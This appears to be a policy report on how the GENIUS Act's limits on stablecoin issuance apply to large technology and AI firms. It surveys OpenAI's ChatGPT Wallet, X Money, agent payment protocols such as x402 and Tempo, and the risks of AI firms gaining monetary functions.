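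The Act sets no numerical threshold for "predominantly engaged". The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation, set it at 85 per cent of revenue or assets, but the committee need not copy that. Gibson Dunn's *The GENIUS Act* explains that financial activities here include those allowed for bank holding companies and those of stablecoin issuers and digital asset companies. Circle and Coinbase should therefore pass easily, and an advertising or software company fails under any sensible threshold. The threshold matters for a company such as the online marketplace Mercado Libre, which earned about two-fifths of its revenue from financial services in 2024.

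### Companies that are not listed

Under section 4(a)(12), a public company is one that has to file regular reports with the SEC. A company usually becomes subject to that duty when it lists its shares or sells them to the public. An unlisted company can also have to report, for example if it sells bonds to the public or if more than 2,000 shareholders of record hold one class of its shares, not counting most employees who received shares as pay.

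An American company below those thresholds needs no unanimous vote and is not subject to the conditions attached to it. It can set up a subsidiary and apply to the Comptroller or a state like anyone else. The tying ban would still bind the subsidiary that issued the coin. Section 4(a)(12) would not limit the parent's use of payment data, although other privacy laws would apply.

Under the Act, any company based outside the United States whose main business is not finance needs the unanimous vote, whether or not it is listed. The drafting is careless, since the clause begins with "any company" and then requires "the public company" to obtain the vote, but the natural reading is that it covers private companies too. A private Chinese technology firm would then need the committee's agreement, while a private American firm of the same size would not.

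Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed an amendment that would have closed the gap for unlisted companies, but Congress passed the Act without it. Bank associations have since asked Congress to go further and end every route by which a commercial company could issue a stablecoin, including the committee's vote. In a joint letter on the rules, the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, and other trade groups also asked regulators to interpret the limit in keeping with the separation of banking and commerce.

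Banks would gain from keeping technology firms out, but their argument about the Act's gap for unlisted companies is sound. The usual reasons for separating banking from commerce apply whether or not the owner's shares trade on an exchange. Listed companies must publish accounts, so if anything the Act is stricter with the companies the public knows more about.

Public listing is easy to check and was a reasonable test in July 2025, when it covered nearly all of the largest technology companies. But it missed SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, which were still private. The 2019 draft bill to keep large technology firms out of finance used a better test for this purpose, based on a company's business and revenue.

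Regulators can probably do little to close the gap through interpretation. The definition of a public company refers to two specific provisions of securities law, and a court would be unlikely to let the committee extend it to companies those provisions do not cover. The Comptroller could still scrutinize an unlisted applicant's commercial parent, but could refuse the application only for reasons of safety and soundness.

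### Which technology firms need the vote?

The table applies the statute's text to the largest technology and AI companies as they stood in early December 2026. This is an interpretation, and neither the committee nor a court has ruled on it.

| Company | Publicly traded | Dollar token of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft | For many years | Only with a unanimous vote |
| SpaceX, including X and xAI | Since June 2026 | Only with a unanimous vote, whichever company in the group issues it |
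| Anthropic | Since November 2026 | Only with a unanimous vote |
| OpenAI | No; it filed confidentially in June 2026 | With an ordinary licence, until it becomes a public company |

The first four are simple cases because they earn most of their money from advertising, shopping, software and computing services, and their payment businesses are small by comparison.

Until SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026, its social network X could have applied for a licence without the committee's agreement. X and the AI company xAI now need that agreement because they are subsidiaries of a listed company that mainly launches rockets and runs satellites. X Money, the payment service on X, does not need it as long as it only moves money that others have issued.

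Anthropic lost the same freedom when it went public on 19 November 2026. OpenAI, which also has a payment product, ChatGPT Wallet, still appeared to be private in early December. A confidential filing lets the SEC review a company's documents before investors see them, but does not by itself require the company to file reports. OpenAI would have to start filing them when its registration took effect, at about the time it sold shares to the public.

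OpenAI could therefore apply for an ordinary licence today, but going public might restrict a coin it had already launched. Section 4(a)(12) has no exception for companies that were already issuing. In August 2026 the Treasury proposed to define issuing as the first transfer of a token by the issuer that gives someone else the right to use, transfer or redeem it (Orrick, *Treasury proposes rule defining key terms and prohibitions for payment stablecoin issuance*, 2026). Under that definition, releasing each new token would count as issuing. After a listing, OpenAI would presumably have to stop releasing new tokens until it had the committee's vote, while the existing ones stayed in circulation.

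It is also unclear whether Microsoft's stake in OpenAI means that OpenAI needs the committee's vote. The stake was about 27 per cent after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and has probably shrunk since. If "wholly or majority owned" describes affiliates as well as subsidiaries, the stake is too small for OpenAI to count as part of Microsoft under this rule. If "affiliates" stands alone, and the committee borrows the 25 per cent test from banking law, OpenAI might already need the vote. The first reading seems more natural, since the second would make the word "subsidiaries" nearly redundant.

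### Rules still to come

The U.S. Congress gave the committee a year, until 18 July 2026, to settle such questions by issuing an interpretive rule on how section 4(a)(12) applies. Two days before the deadline, Chapman and Cutler's *GENIUS Act Rulemaking and Reporting Tracker* (2026) still listed the rule as pending, with no proposal for the public to comment on. The committee appears not to have published one since.

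Other agencies also missed the July deadline. The Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, said in August that he wanted final rules by November so that his office could start processing applications in the new year (The Block, *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November*, 2026). His office finalized them more than a week ahead of that target.

The OCC's stablecoin rule takes effect on 18 January 2027. It covers national banks and their subsidiaries, non-bank companies seeking a federal licence, foreign issuers and some state-licensed issuers. It sets requirements for reserves, redemption, capital, audits and applications, but leaves checks against money laundering and sanctions violations to a separate rule written with the Treasury, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026).

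The Act takes effect on the same day, 18 January 2027. Congress chose that date or 120 days after the final rules, whichever came first, and 120 days after the OCC's rule would be 18 February. The ban on unlicensed issuing does not apply until the Act takes effect, so even Meta could in principle launch a coin without a vote, though it would have to stop issuing within weeks.

The Treasury still has to finish at least two important rules. In April 2026 it proposed principles for judging whether a state's regime is close enough to the federal one. The Treasury Department's *GENIUS Act Broad-Based Principles* (2026) would require states to match the federal rules on reserves and money laundering but would give them more freedom over capital. The August proposal on issuing, open for public comment until 19 October, would also let foreign companies issue tokens without an American licence if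 they reasonably believe the recipients are outside the United States. From 18 July 2028, exchanges and other digital-asset companies could generally offer Americans only coins from permitted issuers.

### The 2026 elections

Congress could also change Section 4(a)(12). The CLARITY Act, a bill to settle which agencies regulate which parts of the cryptocurrency market, would amend the GENIUS Act. Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Enacted* noted that the version before Congress in 2025 would have modified the limits on who may own an issuer. The House passed the bill in July 2025, but it failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026. PYMNTS's *Senate Voted No on Taking Crypto Seriously. What About Wall Street?* (2026) called the failed vote a major setback for the industry.

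Democrats then won Congress in the November elections. The CLARITY Act will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first, and it would then have to start again (Daodu, 2026, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*). Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, was still defending the bill in mid-November, saying it now closed a loophole on tokens that Democrats had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). In early December, with about four weeks left, the bill needed votes from Democrats, who could write their own bill in January.

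The GENIUS Act did not change with the elections and probably will not change soon. A Democratic majority could pass a bill extending section 4(a)(12) to private companies, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Some Republicans share Hawley's dislike of large technology firms, so a narrow amendment to a bill the president wanted might have a better chance than a separate bill.

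Oversight is likely to change sooner. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, is in line to lead it. She could then call hearings and summon the regulators on the review committee. The president still chooses the nominees for all three regulators' posts, but each regulator would have to defend a vote for a technology firm's coin in front of her.

### Meta's return

Meta came back to stablecoins cautiously. In May 2025, while the Senate was debating the GENIUS Act, *Fortune* reported that the company was talking to cryptocurrency firms about using stablecoins to pay people abroad. Meta denied that it had its own coin or planned to issue one. In June, Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask about his plans and warned that a large platform with a private currency could harm competition and privacy.

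In April 2026 Meta began paying some of the creators who earn money from posts on its apps in USDC, a token issued by Circle. Circle holds the reserve and collects the interest, while Meta uses USDC as one way to pay what it owes. Meta has therefore taken on no monetary function, just as a company does not become a bank by paying its suppliers in dollars. Nor has it revived its plan under Libra to run a wallet.

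Warren wrote again in 2026, but this time no committee chair called for a moratorium and no finance minister issued a statement.

### Why the reception was different

By using another company's coin, Meta avoided most of what governments had objected to in 2019. USDC is a claim on dollars, and using it gave Meta no power over the coin's reserve or rules. Nobody had to approve a launch either, because Circle was already issuing USDC, whereas Silvergate would have had to create a new coin for Diem.

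But using another company's stablecoin did not prevent political opposition to an earlier Facebook project. In October 2021 Facebook started a small trial of its Novi wallet, formerly called Calibra, in the United States and Guatemala. The wallet used Pax Dollar, a stablecoin issued by Paxos. On the same day five Democratic senators, including Warren and Blumenthal, demanded that Facebook stop the trial. It ran until September 2022, when Meta closed the wallet. Using Paxos's coin does seem to have protected Facebook from regulators in 2021. Novi was also a consumer wallet that Facebook ran itself, so it resembled Calibra more closely than the creator payments do.

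The change of administration explains more of the political difference. President Biden's officials were wary of cryptocurrency, whereas President Trump wanted to promote it. Trump also had a private interest, because his family has a stake in World Liberty Financial, which launched a dollar stablecoin in March 2025. But the change of administration cannot be the whole explanation, since 18 Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, which passed the Senate 68 to 30 and the House 308 to 122.

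Lobbying may account for some of those Democratic votes. Fairshake, a political fund paid for mainly by cryptocurrency companies, and its affiliates spent more than 130 million dollars on the 2024 congressional elections and supported candidates from both parties. It is hard to tell how much the money mattered, because a legislator could reasonably prefer a regulated stablecoin market to the unregulated one that already existed. The industry's spending also has limited influence, as the Senate vote of September 2026 showed. Meta benefited indirectly, because the industry lobbied for a law that made stablecoins respectable, and Meta could then use them without asking Congress.

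The government also had a stronger financial reason to welcome stablecoins than it had in 2019, when only about half of Libra's first proposed reserve would have been in dollars. Every dollar of USDC adds to the demand for short-term government debt, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in 2025 that the stablecoin market could reach 2 trillion dollars. If issuers kept 80 per cent of that in treasury bills, they would hold 1.6 trillion dollars' worth. The extra demand would be smaller, because some of the money would come from funds that already hold bills. The OCC's announcement of its final rule, which Traders Magazine's *US Office Of The Comptroller Of The Currency Finalizes Rule* (2026) reproduces, refers to Abraham Lincoln's national banking legislation, which also required banks to buy federal debt before they could issue notes.

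That motive helps explain why the administration supported the law, but it hardly explains why Meta met so little resistance, because payments to creators add almost nothing to the demand for treasury bills. The small scale of these payments is probably one reason for the lack of resistance. Facebook had proposed Libra for all its users, while the new service pays only some of the people Meta already owed money.

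Congress still did not trust Meta when it passed the law that made stablecoins respectable. Section 4(a)(12) of that law would apply in full to a coin that Meta issued. Warren and the banks oppose such a coin for different reasons, and either could press the three officials who would vote on it, any one of whom could block it.

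## Which payment and monetary functions do the leading AI firms have today?

None of the leading AI firms issues its own money today. OpenAI has a payment interface. The social network X, which shares an owner with the AI company xAI, has a wallet that keeps its users' balances in ordinary banks. OpenAI and Anthropic have advised on a new payment network backed by Stripe, and Google has joined a group of companies that plans to launch a dollar stablecoin. Nearly all of this is on the first two steps of the ladder from paying to issuing, and much of it is still small.

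### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI began releasing ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026. It lets "dots", AI agents that carry out tasks for a ChatGPT user, pay with the user's own card. OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, describes how a purchase works. Suppose a user wants running shoes that cost 120 dollars:

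1. The user saves a card in ChatGPT, which is necessary only once.
2. The user asks a dot for the shoes. The dot finds a shop and prepares the order.
3. The user sees the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check.
4. The card network issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, which works at the shop's existing checkout.
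5. The shop charges the substitute number, and the charge lands on the real card.

Payment companies call the substitute number a token, but it is unrelated to stablecoin tokens. Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card number, which limits what a thief could steal from either.

OpenAI never holds the 120 dollars. The user's bank decides whether to approve the charge, and the card network decides whether to issue the number. Under the partnership that Visa and OpenAI announced in June, OpenAI would be responsible for the agents' browsing and buying, while Visa would authorise the payments and watch for fraud (Quartz, 2026). The shop still sets the price and handles delivery and returns. OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, according to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT Wallet is on the first step of the ladder because users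 keep no money in it. OpenAI controls the interface, including how the agent searches for a product.

Card rules already protect a customer who receives a faulty item, but they fit less well when an AI agent makes the mistake. If the user asks for size 42 and the agent orders size 43, the request was clear and the shop sent what the order specified. Visa's Jack Forestell told Fortune (2026) that Visa might handle disputes differently when "something happened in the middle that caused a problem", and that it was changing the data it collects to prevent such cases.

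For now, the user can spot the wrong size before approving the order, and each approval leaves a record. But OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over whole purchases, setting limits on spending, categories or time periods in advance. Nobody would then check each order, so disputes of this kind would probably become more common.

So far, the wallet is open only to adults in the United States who have an eligible American card and subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive plan for individuals. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, but fewer than 100 million of them, or roughly 8 per cent, pay for it, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). Only some of those paying users subscribe to Pro.

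OpenAI also needs shops to let its agents buy from them. Amazon stops outside agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced two days before the launch that it would block them from booking tickets. Fraud filters may reject other purchases by mistake, because shops have spent years tuning them to block bots. OpenAI has published a guide to help shops recognise its agents by their digital signatures, and is working with four anti-fraud companies. Alipay did not have this problem when it started because it served Alibaba's own marketplace, but OpenAI has no marketplace. It launched Instant Checkout in the autumn of 2025, soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 had turned to helping users find and compare products.

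ChatGPT users can also buy cryptocurrency, including the stablecoin USDC, through an app made by the payment company MoonPay. The app fills in the order and the user pays on MoonPay's website, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats*. OpenAI again provides only the place where the purchase starts.

### X Money

X Money is one step higher because people keep balances in it. SpaceX owns both X and xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. X Money began rolling out to X Premium subscribers on 27 July 2026 (Washenko, 2026, *X Money begins limited US rollout*). A day later, AP's *Elon Musk launches invite-only X Money with a Visa debit card* (2026) described it as still open only by invitation, whereas the Milken Institute's *FinTech in Focus* (2026) dates the end of the invitation-only stage to the July rollout.

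X Money customers get a deposit account, free transfers to other X users and a Visa debit card. Cross River Bank in New Jersey provides the accounts. X also has a programme that spreads large balances each night across up to 40 insured banks, according to *X Money Launches with Ambitious Features* (Nawrocki, 2026). Each bank's deposit insurance covers 250,000 dollars, so a customer could have up to 10 million dollars insured.

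A customer's money in X Money is therefore a claim on banks. Unlike Alipay and Tencent, X issues no promise to pay that strangers could pass on to each other, so X Money is a payment function rather than a monetary one.

Deposit insurance pays out when a bank fails, but not when the company that runs the app fails. This mattered in 2024, when Synapse, which kept customer records for several financial apps, went bankrupt. Its trustee found that the banks held $65 million to $96 million less than customers were owed.

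X Money pays up to 6 per cent interest, but a customer must deposit at least 1,000 dollars and subscribe to X Premium, which costs at least 8 dollars a month. AP calculated that a customer needs 1,600 dollars in the account for the interest to cover the subscription. The Federal Reserve's target rate was 3.5 to 3.75 per cent in March. If the banks earn about that much on the deposits, paying 6 per cent leaves a shortfall of roughly 24 dollars a year on each 1,000 dollars. The annual subscription of 96 dollars covers that shortfall on balances up to about 4,000 dollars. On larger balances, X or its bank loses money on the customer unless it has other income. Ben Danner, an analyst at Javelin Strategy & Research, told Nawrocki he would be surprised if such offers lasted long.

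X could not have made the same offer with a stablecoin, because the GENIUS Act bars issuers from paying holders interest. As long as X is trying to attract savers, a partner bank suits it better than its own coin.

X needs licences from individual states to move customers' money without being a bank. By August it had them in 41 states and Washington, DC, and was waiting for New York and Massachusetts. Some New York legislators have urged their state's regulator to refuse, citing Musk's involvement with X's payment competitors while he worked at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

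### Warren's letter to Musk

Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a similar concern in a letter to Musk on 14 April 2026, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. She asked whether anyone from DOGE had seen confidential information about X Money's competitors held by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. The bureau had finalised a rule in 2024 that let it supervise large payment apps. In February 2025 DOGE officials entered its headquarters, and Musk posted "CFPB RIP". The bureau's acting director then tried to dismiss almost 90 per cent of its staff.

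She asked Musk 13 questions and gave him a week to answer. They included how X would pay for the 6 per cent interest, whether it would profit from data on customers' purchases, and how it would explain that deposit insurance does not cover X's own failure. She also pointed out that regulators had taken action against Cross River Bank in 2018 and 2023.

Warren suspected that X would issue a stablecoin using the GENIUS Act's gap for companies that are not publicly traded, and asked whether Musk had lobbied for it. X lost access to that gap when SpaceX listed its shares in June. X Money launched without cryptocurrency features.

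Much of Warren's letter was about X's record as a social network, including child abuse images and subscriptions sold to people under American sanctions. The senators who wrote to Visa, Mastercard and Stripe in 2019 had also focused on Facebook's record. But the company Warren wrote to didn't need political support from card networks' senior managers to continue its project, and existing law already allowed its service. She could ask questions but not stop the launch. The states that have yet to grant licences have more direct power over it.

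X may also become a place where AI agents make payments. Adams (2026), in *Elon Musk's 'bank' is live. What it needs to threaten fintechs*, reported that the company was laying the groundwork for this and that analysts thought X Money needed such services to thrive. If Grok could spend from X Money balances, SpaceX would own the agent, the interface and the wallet, whereas OpenAI has only the agent and the interface.

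### Networks built for agents

Agents also buy things for their own work. An agent researching a market might need a paid database, rented computing power and an answer from a specialised AI model, all for one task. Ledger Insights' *Stripe, Paradigm launch Tempo blockchain alongside machine payments standard* explains that a service typically expects a new customer to create an account, choose a subscription and enter payment details. This is impractical for an agent that needs dozens of services.

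Cards are also expensive for tiny payments. Stripe's standard US fee for an online card payment has long been 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. A seller who charged 1 cent for a page of data would lose about 29 cents on each sale.

Coinbase released a standard called x402 in May 2025 to solve this problem. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a web error code that had gone almost unused since the 1990s. When an agent requests a paid file, the seller's server replies with this code and a price. The agent's software signs a stablecoin payment, usually in USDC, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks the payment and sends the file. Neither side has to open an account with the other.

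Stripe and Tempo, a new blockchain company, released the rival Machine Payments Protocol in March 2026. It follows a similar sequence, but an agent can also set aside a sum at the start of a task and draw on it for many small purchases. Sellers can accept cards as well as stablecoins.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, mainly deals with permission. The user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy and on what terms, and the seller and payment companies can check it in a dispute. That is the problem Forestell described. Google designed the protocol to work with cards, bank transfers and stablecoins, so a payment could use Google's mandate and Coinbase's method of paying.

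Tempo, backed by Stripe and the investment firm Paradigm, is the most ambitious of these projects because it is a payment network as well as a standard. It raised $500 million at a $5 billion valuation in a round announced in October 2025, and it launched in March 2026 (Kubinec, 2026, *Stripe and Paradigm-backed blockchain Tempo launches advisory unit to promote stablecoin adoption*). Tempo is working with the delivery company DoorDash on a way to pay couriers in stablecoins.

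OpenAI and Anthropic were among Tempo's "design partners", along with Visa, Mastercard, Deutsche Bank and Shopify. Ledger Insights reads this broad list as a sign that Tempo wants to be neutral infrastructure without a single commercial sponsor. The list is weak evidence of neutrality, since Stripe and Paradigm still launched the network, and Libra also had an impressive list of members. It is also weak evidence of the AI firms' power, because design partners advise on how a system should work, and that role gives them neither ownership nor a say over who may join. Tempo and its backers hold the network step of the ladder here, and stablecoin issuers supply the money.

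The protocol also works outside Tempo's blockchain. *Ripple Bets on Stripe and Tempo's Payment Standard* (Smith, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency company Ripple adopted it in September 2026 so that agents could pay with XRP, the cryptocurrency associated with Ripple, and RLUSD, its dollar stablecoin. No single company will easily control agent payments if sellers accept several standards and coins, but if one standard wins, its owner will be in a stronger position.

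Measured payment volume has been tiny. In March 2026 the data firm Artemis put the volume on x402 at about 28,000 dollars a day, in payments averaging about 20 cents, and thought that much of the activity was artificial. At that rate, x402 would carry about 10 million dollars in a year, while USDC transfers of all kinds averaged roughly 150 billion dollars a day in the third quarter. Use has been growing since, according to PYMNTS's *AI Micropayments Point to Crypto’s Role in Agentic Commerce* (2026).

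Some specialist companies are preparing to take on more of these functions. In September the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency conditionally approved three new trust banks, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Opens Three Bank Doors to Stablecoins and AI Agents* (2026). None of the three is a leading AI firm, though one, Catena, grew out of a start-up that set out to build a financial institution for AI agents.

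### Is prepaid AI credit money?

AI firms issue one kind of claim themselves, prepaid credit for their own services. Whether it counts as money depends on whether people can transfer it, whether they can redeem it for dollars, and whether anyone else states prices in it.

OpenAI sells gift cards in the United States for 15 to 250 dollars. Redeeming one adds its full value to a balance that can pay for ChatGPT subscriptions and usage credits. Customers cannot transfer this balance to another account, withdraw it or exchange it for cash. OpenAI's *Using your ChatGPT balance* makes an exception for gift-card funds where the law requires a cash payment. Eligible refunds go back into the balance. The balance cannot pay for developer credit, which OpenAI sells separately.

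The ChatGPT balance therefore fails the first two tests. It is a closed-loop balance, and more restrictive than mining-company scrip, which a miner who needed cash could sell to a saloon at a discount. An unredeemed gift card is slightly closer to money. Someone could pay a friend with an unused 50-dollar card, but the friend would have to trust that nobody had already used its PIN, so people do not accept such cards with no questions asked.

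The balance also fails the third test, because OpenAI states it in dollars. Usage credits are a separate unit for some of OpenAI's services, and OpenAI decides what they buy, much as an airline decides how many miles a free flight takes. Credits would become a unit of account in the wider economy only if other companies began to quote prices or pay wages in them.

OpenAI can use the money customers keep in their accounts until they spend it, which resembles seigniorage on a small scale. If 10 million customers each left 20 dollars in their accounts, OpenAI would hold 200 million dollars and could earn 8 million a year on it at 4 per cent. Unlike a stablecoin issuer, it would never have to sell assets quickly to repay customers, because it owes them services rather than cash.

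### Computing power as income

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested an idea that would come closer to money, which he called "universal basic compute". On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, he wondered whether people might one day receive a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, GPT-7, instead of a cash income. They could use their share, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research.

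Altman's share would pass the test of transfer, since people could sell it, but its value in dollars would not be fixed. If everyone received 1,000 hours a year on an AI chip and an hour sold for 2 dollars, the grant would be worth 2,000 dollars. If new chips halved the price, the next year's grant would be worth 1,000 dollars. A shop that charged 10 hours for a 20-dollar shirt would then have to charge 20 hours to receive the same amount in dollars.

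Few shops would want to state prices in such a unit, and few employers would want to write contracts in it. Libra's basket had a milder version of the same problem. Computing power is also hard to store. Hours lost while a chip sits idle today can't be used tomorrow, so a saved hour is a promise that somebody will have a chip free later. If everyone used their saved hours in the same month, the provider would have to ration them, and hours would lose value when people wanted them most.

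Handing out computing power would give everyone a stake in something that may become very valuable, whereas cash does not automatically rise with the value of AI. But people who need to pay rent would sell their share at once. They would end up with cash anyway, minus the cost of selling, and would bear the risk that the price had fallen. A government that wanted to share the gains from AI could tax AI companies and pay people in dollars. Altman proposed something close to this in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, in which a national fund would tax large companies and land and distribute shares and dollars to citizens.

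As Altman described it, the share of computing power is closer to a tradable voucher than to money, and nobody has issued it yet. It would become private money if people began accepting it from strangers as payment for ordinary goods. The company supplying the computing would then control how much of this money existed and have some control over its value.

### Google, Meta and the nearest thing to a monetary function

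Google is closer to having a monetary function than OpenAI or X because it is part of Open USD, a dollar stablecoin. More than 140 companies, including Google, Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Coinbase, announced the coin in June 2026. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe had left Libra in October 2019. According to the Milken Institute, an independent company called Open Standard will run Open USD, and in August it still expected to launch the coin by the end of the year.

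Partners in Open USD can create and redeem coins without fees and will keep nearly all the income from the reserve. On those terms, the platform in the earlier example would receive close to 400 million dollars a year instead of 200 million. Google could collect most of the seigniorage on coins its users held, but it would be one of more than 140 partners and would not choose the reserve assets or set the rules alone.

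The threat to existing issuers pushed Circle's shares down about 15 per cent in two trading sessions. It is much less clear whether Open USD will succeed. USDG, an earlier stablecoin launched with the support of several cryptocurrency exchanges, has reached only about 3 billion dollars.

Meta pays some creators in USDC and runs payments in WhatsApp in Brazil and India, but it issues none of the money involved. Anthropic has the smallest role of the five firms below.

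| Company | Main payment activity | Step on the ladder | Who issues the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Wallet | Interface | The users' banks |
| SpaceX (X and xAI) | X Money | Wallet | Cross River and other banks |
| Google | Google Pay, the Agent Payments Protocol, membership of Open USD | Interface, with a planned share in an issuer's income | Banks now, Open Standard later |
| Meta | WhatsApp payments, payments to creators | Interface | Banks and Circle |
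| Anthropic | Design partner of Tempo | None | Not applicable |

Stripe, which is not an AI firm, is active on the most steps. It works with OpenAI on the card payments that agents make, backs the Tempo network and helped write the Machine Payments Protocol. It also owns Bridge, a stablecoin company that won conditional approval for a federal trust bank charter in February 2026.

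## How would monetary functions add to an AI firm's power, and what would check it?

An AI firm whose software makes payments could already influence where people shop, learn much about their finances and cut off some of its customers. Issuing its own money would strengthen all three powers and earn the firm interest on the reserve backing that money. A very large coin might also give the firm some hold over the government. If the coin had its own unit of account, the firm could change the value of everyone's savings in it. That would be the greatest of these powers, but there is little sign that any company could get it.

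| Source of power | Does the firm need to issue money? | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Steering purchases | No | Duties of neutrality |
| Combining payment data with AI data | No, but an issuer may see more | Limits on use |
| Refusing service | No, but an issuer can also freeze coins in other companies' wallets | Rights of appeal, rival providers |
| Income from a reserve | Yes, though a distributor can share in it | The ban on interest, competition |
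| Leverage over the state | Yes for holding its debt, no for being too important to fail | Size limits, full reserves |
| A closed unit of account | Yes | Redemption at par |

### Currencies built around platforms

*The Digitalization of Money* (Brunnermeier, James and Landau, 2019) explains how a technology firm's currency might succeed even if it is mediocre money. People usually want money that keeps its value and that others accept. A platform's currency also comes with recommendations, ratings and access to the platform's other users, and people may choose it for those reasons. The paper calls this combination the "re-bundling" of money.

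The three economists thought this could reverse the usual order of the financial system, in which a bank deals with the customer and offers payments as one of its services. Instead, a payment platform would deal with the customer, while banks and insurers worked behind it. ChatGPT Wallet already looks a little like this, because the user deals with OpenAI and a bank approves the charge in the background.

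The paper covers shopping and social platforms but not AI assistants. Extending it to them seems reasonable, since an assistant can help people decide what to buy as well as pay for it. The paper's prediction that platforms would have their own currencies has proved less accurate. Alipay and Tencent still use the yuan, and Libra never launched.

### Steering purchases

Suppose a user asks an AI firm's agent for running shoes, and ten shops sell a suitable pair. The agent will suggest one or two, and the user may never see the others. The firm could favour shops that pay it a commission, shops it partly owns or shops that accept its coin. If 20 million people each spent 200 dollars a month through their agents, the total would be 48 billion dollars a year. If the firm steered a tenth of that to shops paying a 5 per cent commission, it would earn 240 million dollars a year, and few users would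 notice.

OpenAI takes no cut of purchases for now, so it has less reason to do this. The nearest evidence comes from older platforms. The BIS's *Big tech in finance* (2019), a chapter of its annual report, describes them as "bottlenecks" that other companies have to pass through to reach customers. A platform that sells banks' products alongside its own can favour its own or charge the banks more for access. The BIS presented this mainly as a potential danger, though concern about it had already led India to bar the main online marketplaces from selling products supplied by their affiliates.

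A search engine can steer shoppers without handling payments, by changing the order of its results. Handling the payment makes steering easier, because the agent can finish the purchase before the user compares prices, and the firm knows which sales to charge commission on. Issuing money would give the firm another reason to steer. It could help its coin get started by sending shoppers to shops that accepted the coin, and other shops would then accept it to stay visible.

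A duty of neutrality could require the agent to follow the user's instructions, disclose any commission and offer every payment method that the shop accepts. Regulators could check the last two fairly easily. It is harder to check whether the agent's ranking follows the user's instructions, because a request like "good shoes for under 120 dollars" has no single right answer. Regulators would have to compare thousands of recorded recommendations to find a bias, and those records would contain private requests. A ban like India's is simpler to enforce, but it also stops a platform from selling its own product when that product is the best one.

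### Combining payment data with AI data

According to the BIS, large technology firms grow through a loop in which more users generate more data, the firm uses that data to improve its services, and better services attract more users. Payments are especially useful in this loop because nearly all economic activity involves one. Brunnermeier and colleagues give the example of a lender that can predict repayment much better from an applicant's income and purchases than from a credit score.

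An AI firm would also know what people had told its chatbot. If a user asked in March how to negotiate with a landlord, and their salary stopped arriving in April, the firm could infer more from the two facts together than from either alone.

There is good evidence that such data can help people. The BIS studied loans that the online marketplace Mercado Libre made to small sellers in Argentina. The company's own ratings sorted sellers into groups with expected losses ranging from 0 to 10.2 per cent, compared with 0.7 to 2.8 per cent for the credit bureau's groups. These finer distinctions allowed Mercado Libre to make 30 per cent of its loans to sellers the bureau considered high-risk. But the BIS cautioned that nobody had tested the ratings through a full business cycle, and that it had not compared them with everything a bank's loan officer might know.

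The same precision would let a lender work out the highest rate each borrower would accept. A borrower who could get a 5,000-dollar loan at 8 per cent elsewhere but accepted 14 per cent from an app they trusted would pay an extra 300 dollars a year. The BIS also worried that insurers would use personal data to exclude high-risk people. Its evidence of harm was thinner than its evidence of benefit, and it relied on anecdotes for its claim that platforms can influence users without their knowledge.

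One possible remedy is to give customers ownership of their data so they can take it to a rival. The BIS doubted this would be enough, because a new piece of data is worth more to a firm that already has a lot of data. Large firms would outbid smaller ones for it and might end up further ahead. The BIS thought well-designed limits on how firms use data might work better.

Strict limits on the use of payment data would hurt people like Mercado Libre's high-risk sellers and make fraud harder to detect. A narrower rule could let a firm use the data to check for fraud and assess loans that customers request, but forbid using it for advertising, individual pricing or training AI models. The GENIUS Act's condition on data is much weaker, since it binds only some issuers and doesn't apply if the customer consents.

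Issuing money would let the firm see more payments. A wallet company sees its own customers' payments, but if people held only the firm's coin, the firm could also track payments it had not initiated. Brunnermeier and colleagues call such issuers "information oligopolists" because banks would have to buy data they now collect themselves.

### Refusing service to a person or business

Payment companies must refuse some customers to stop fraud and obey sanctions. A refusal does more damage when the same company provides other things the customer needs. The BIS suggested that a platform could make borrowers repay by threatening to downgrade them or shut them out, and cited anecdotal evidence from Argentina and China. Mining companies had a harsher version of this power over strikers. Someone cut off by an AI firm might lose their assistant, their stored work and their wallet at once.

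A business could be equally exposed. A shop with a million dollars of sales and 50,000 dollars of profit might get a fifth of its sales through one firm's agents. If it earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales before fixed costs, losing those sales would cost it 60,000 dollars and leave it with a loss.

An AI firm that only provides payments can cut off a customer by closing their wallet account, but the customer can usually take the money elsewhere. Changing wallets would not help if the firm also issued the coin, because an issuer can freeze a coin in any wallet. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to freeze coins when they receive a lawful order.

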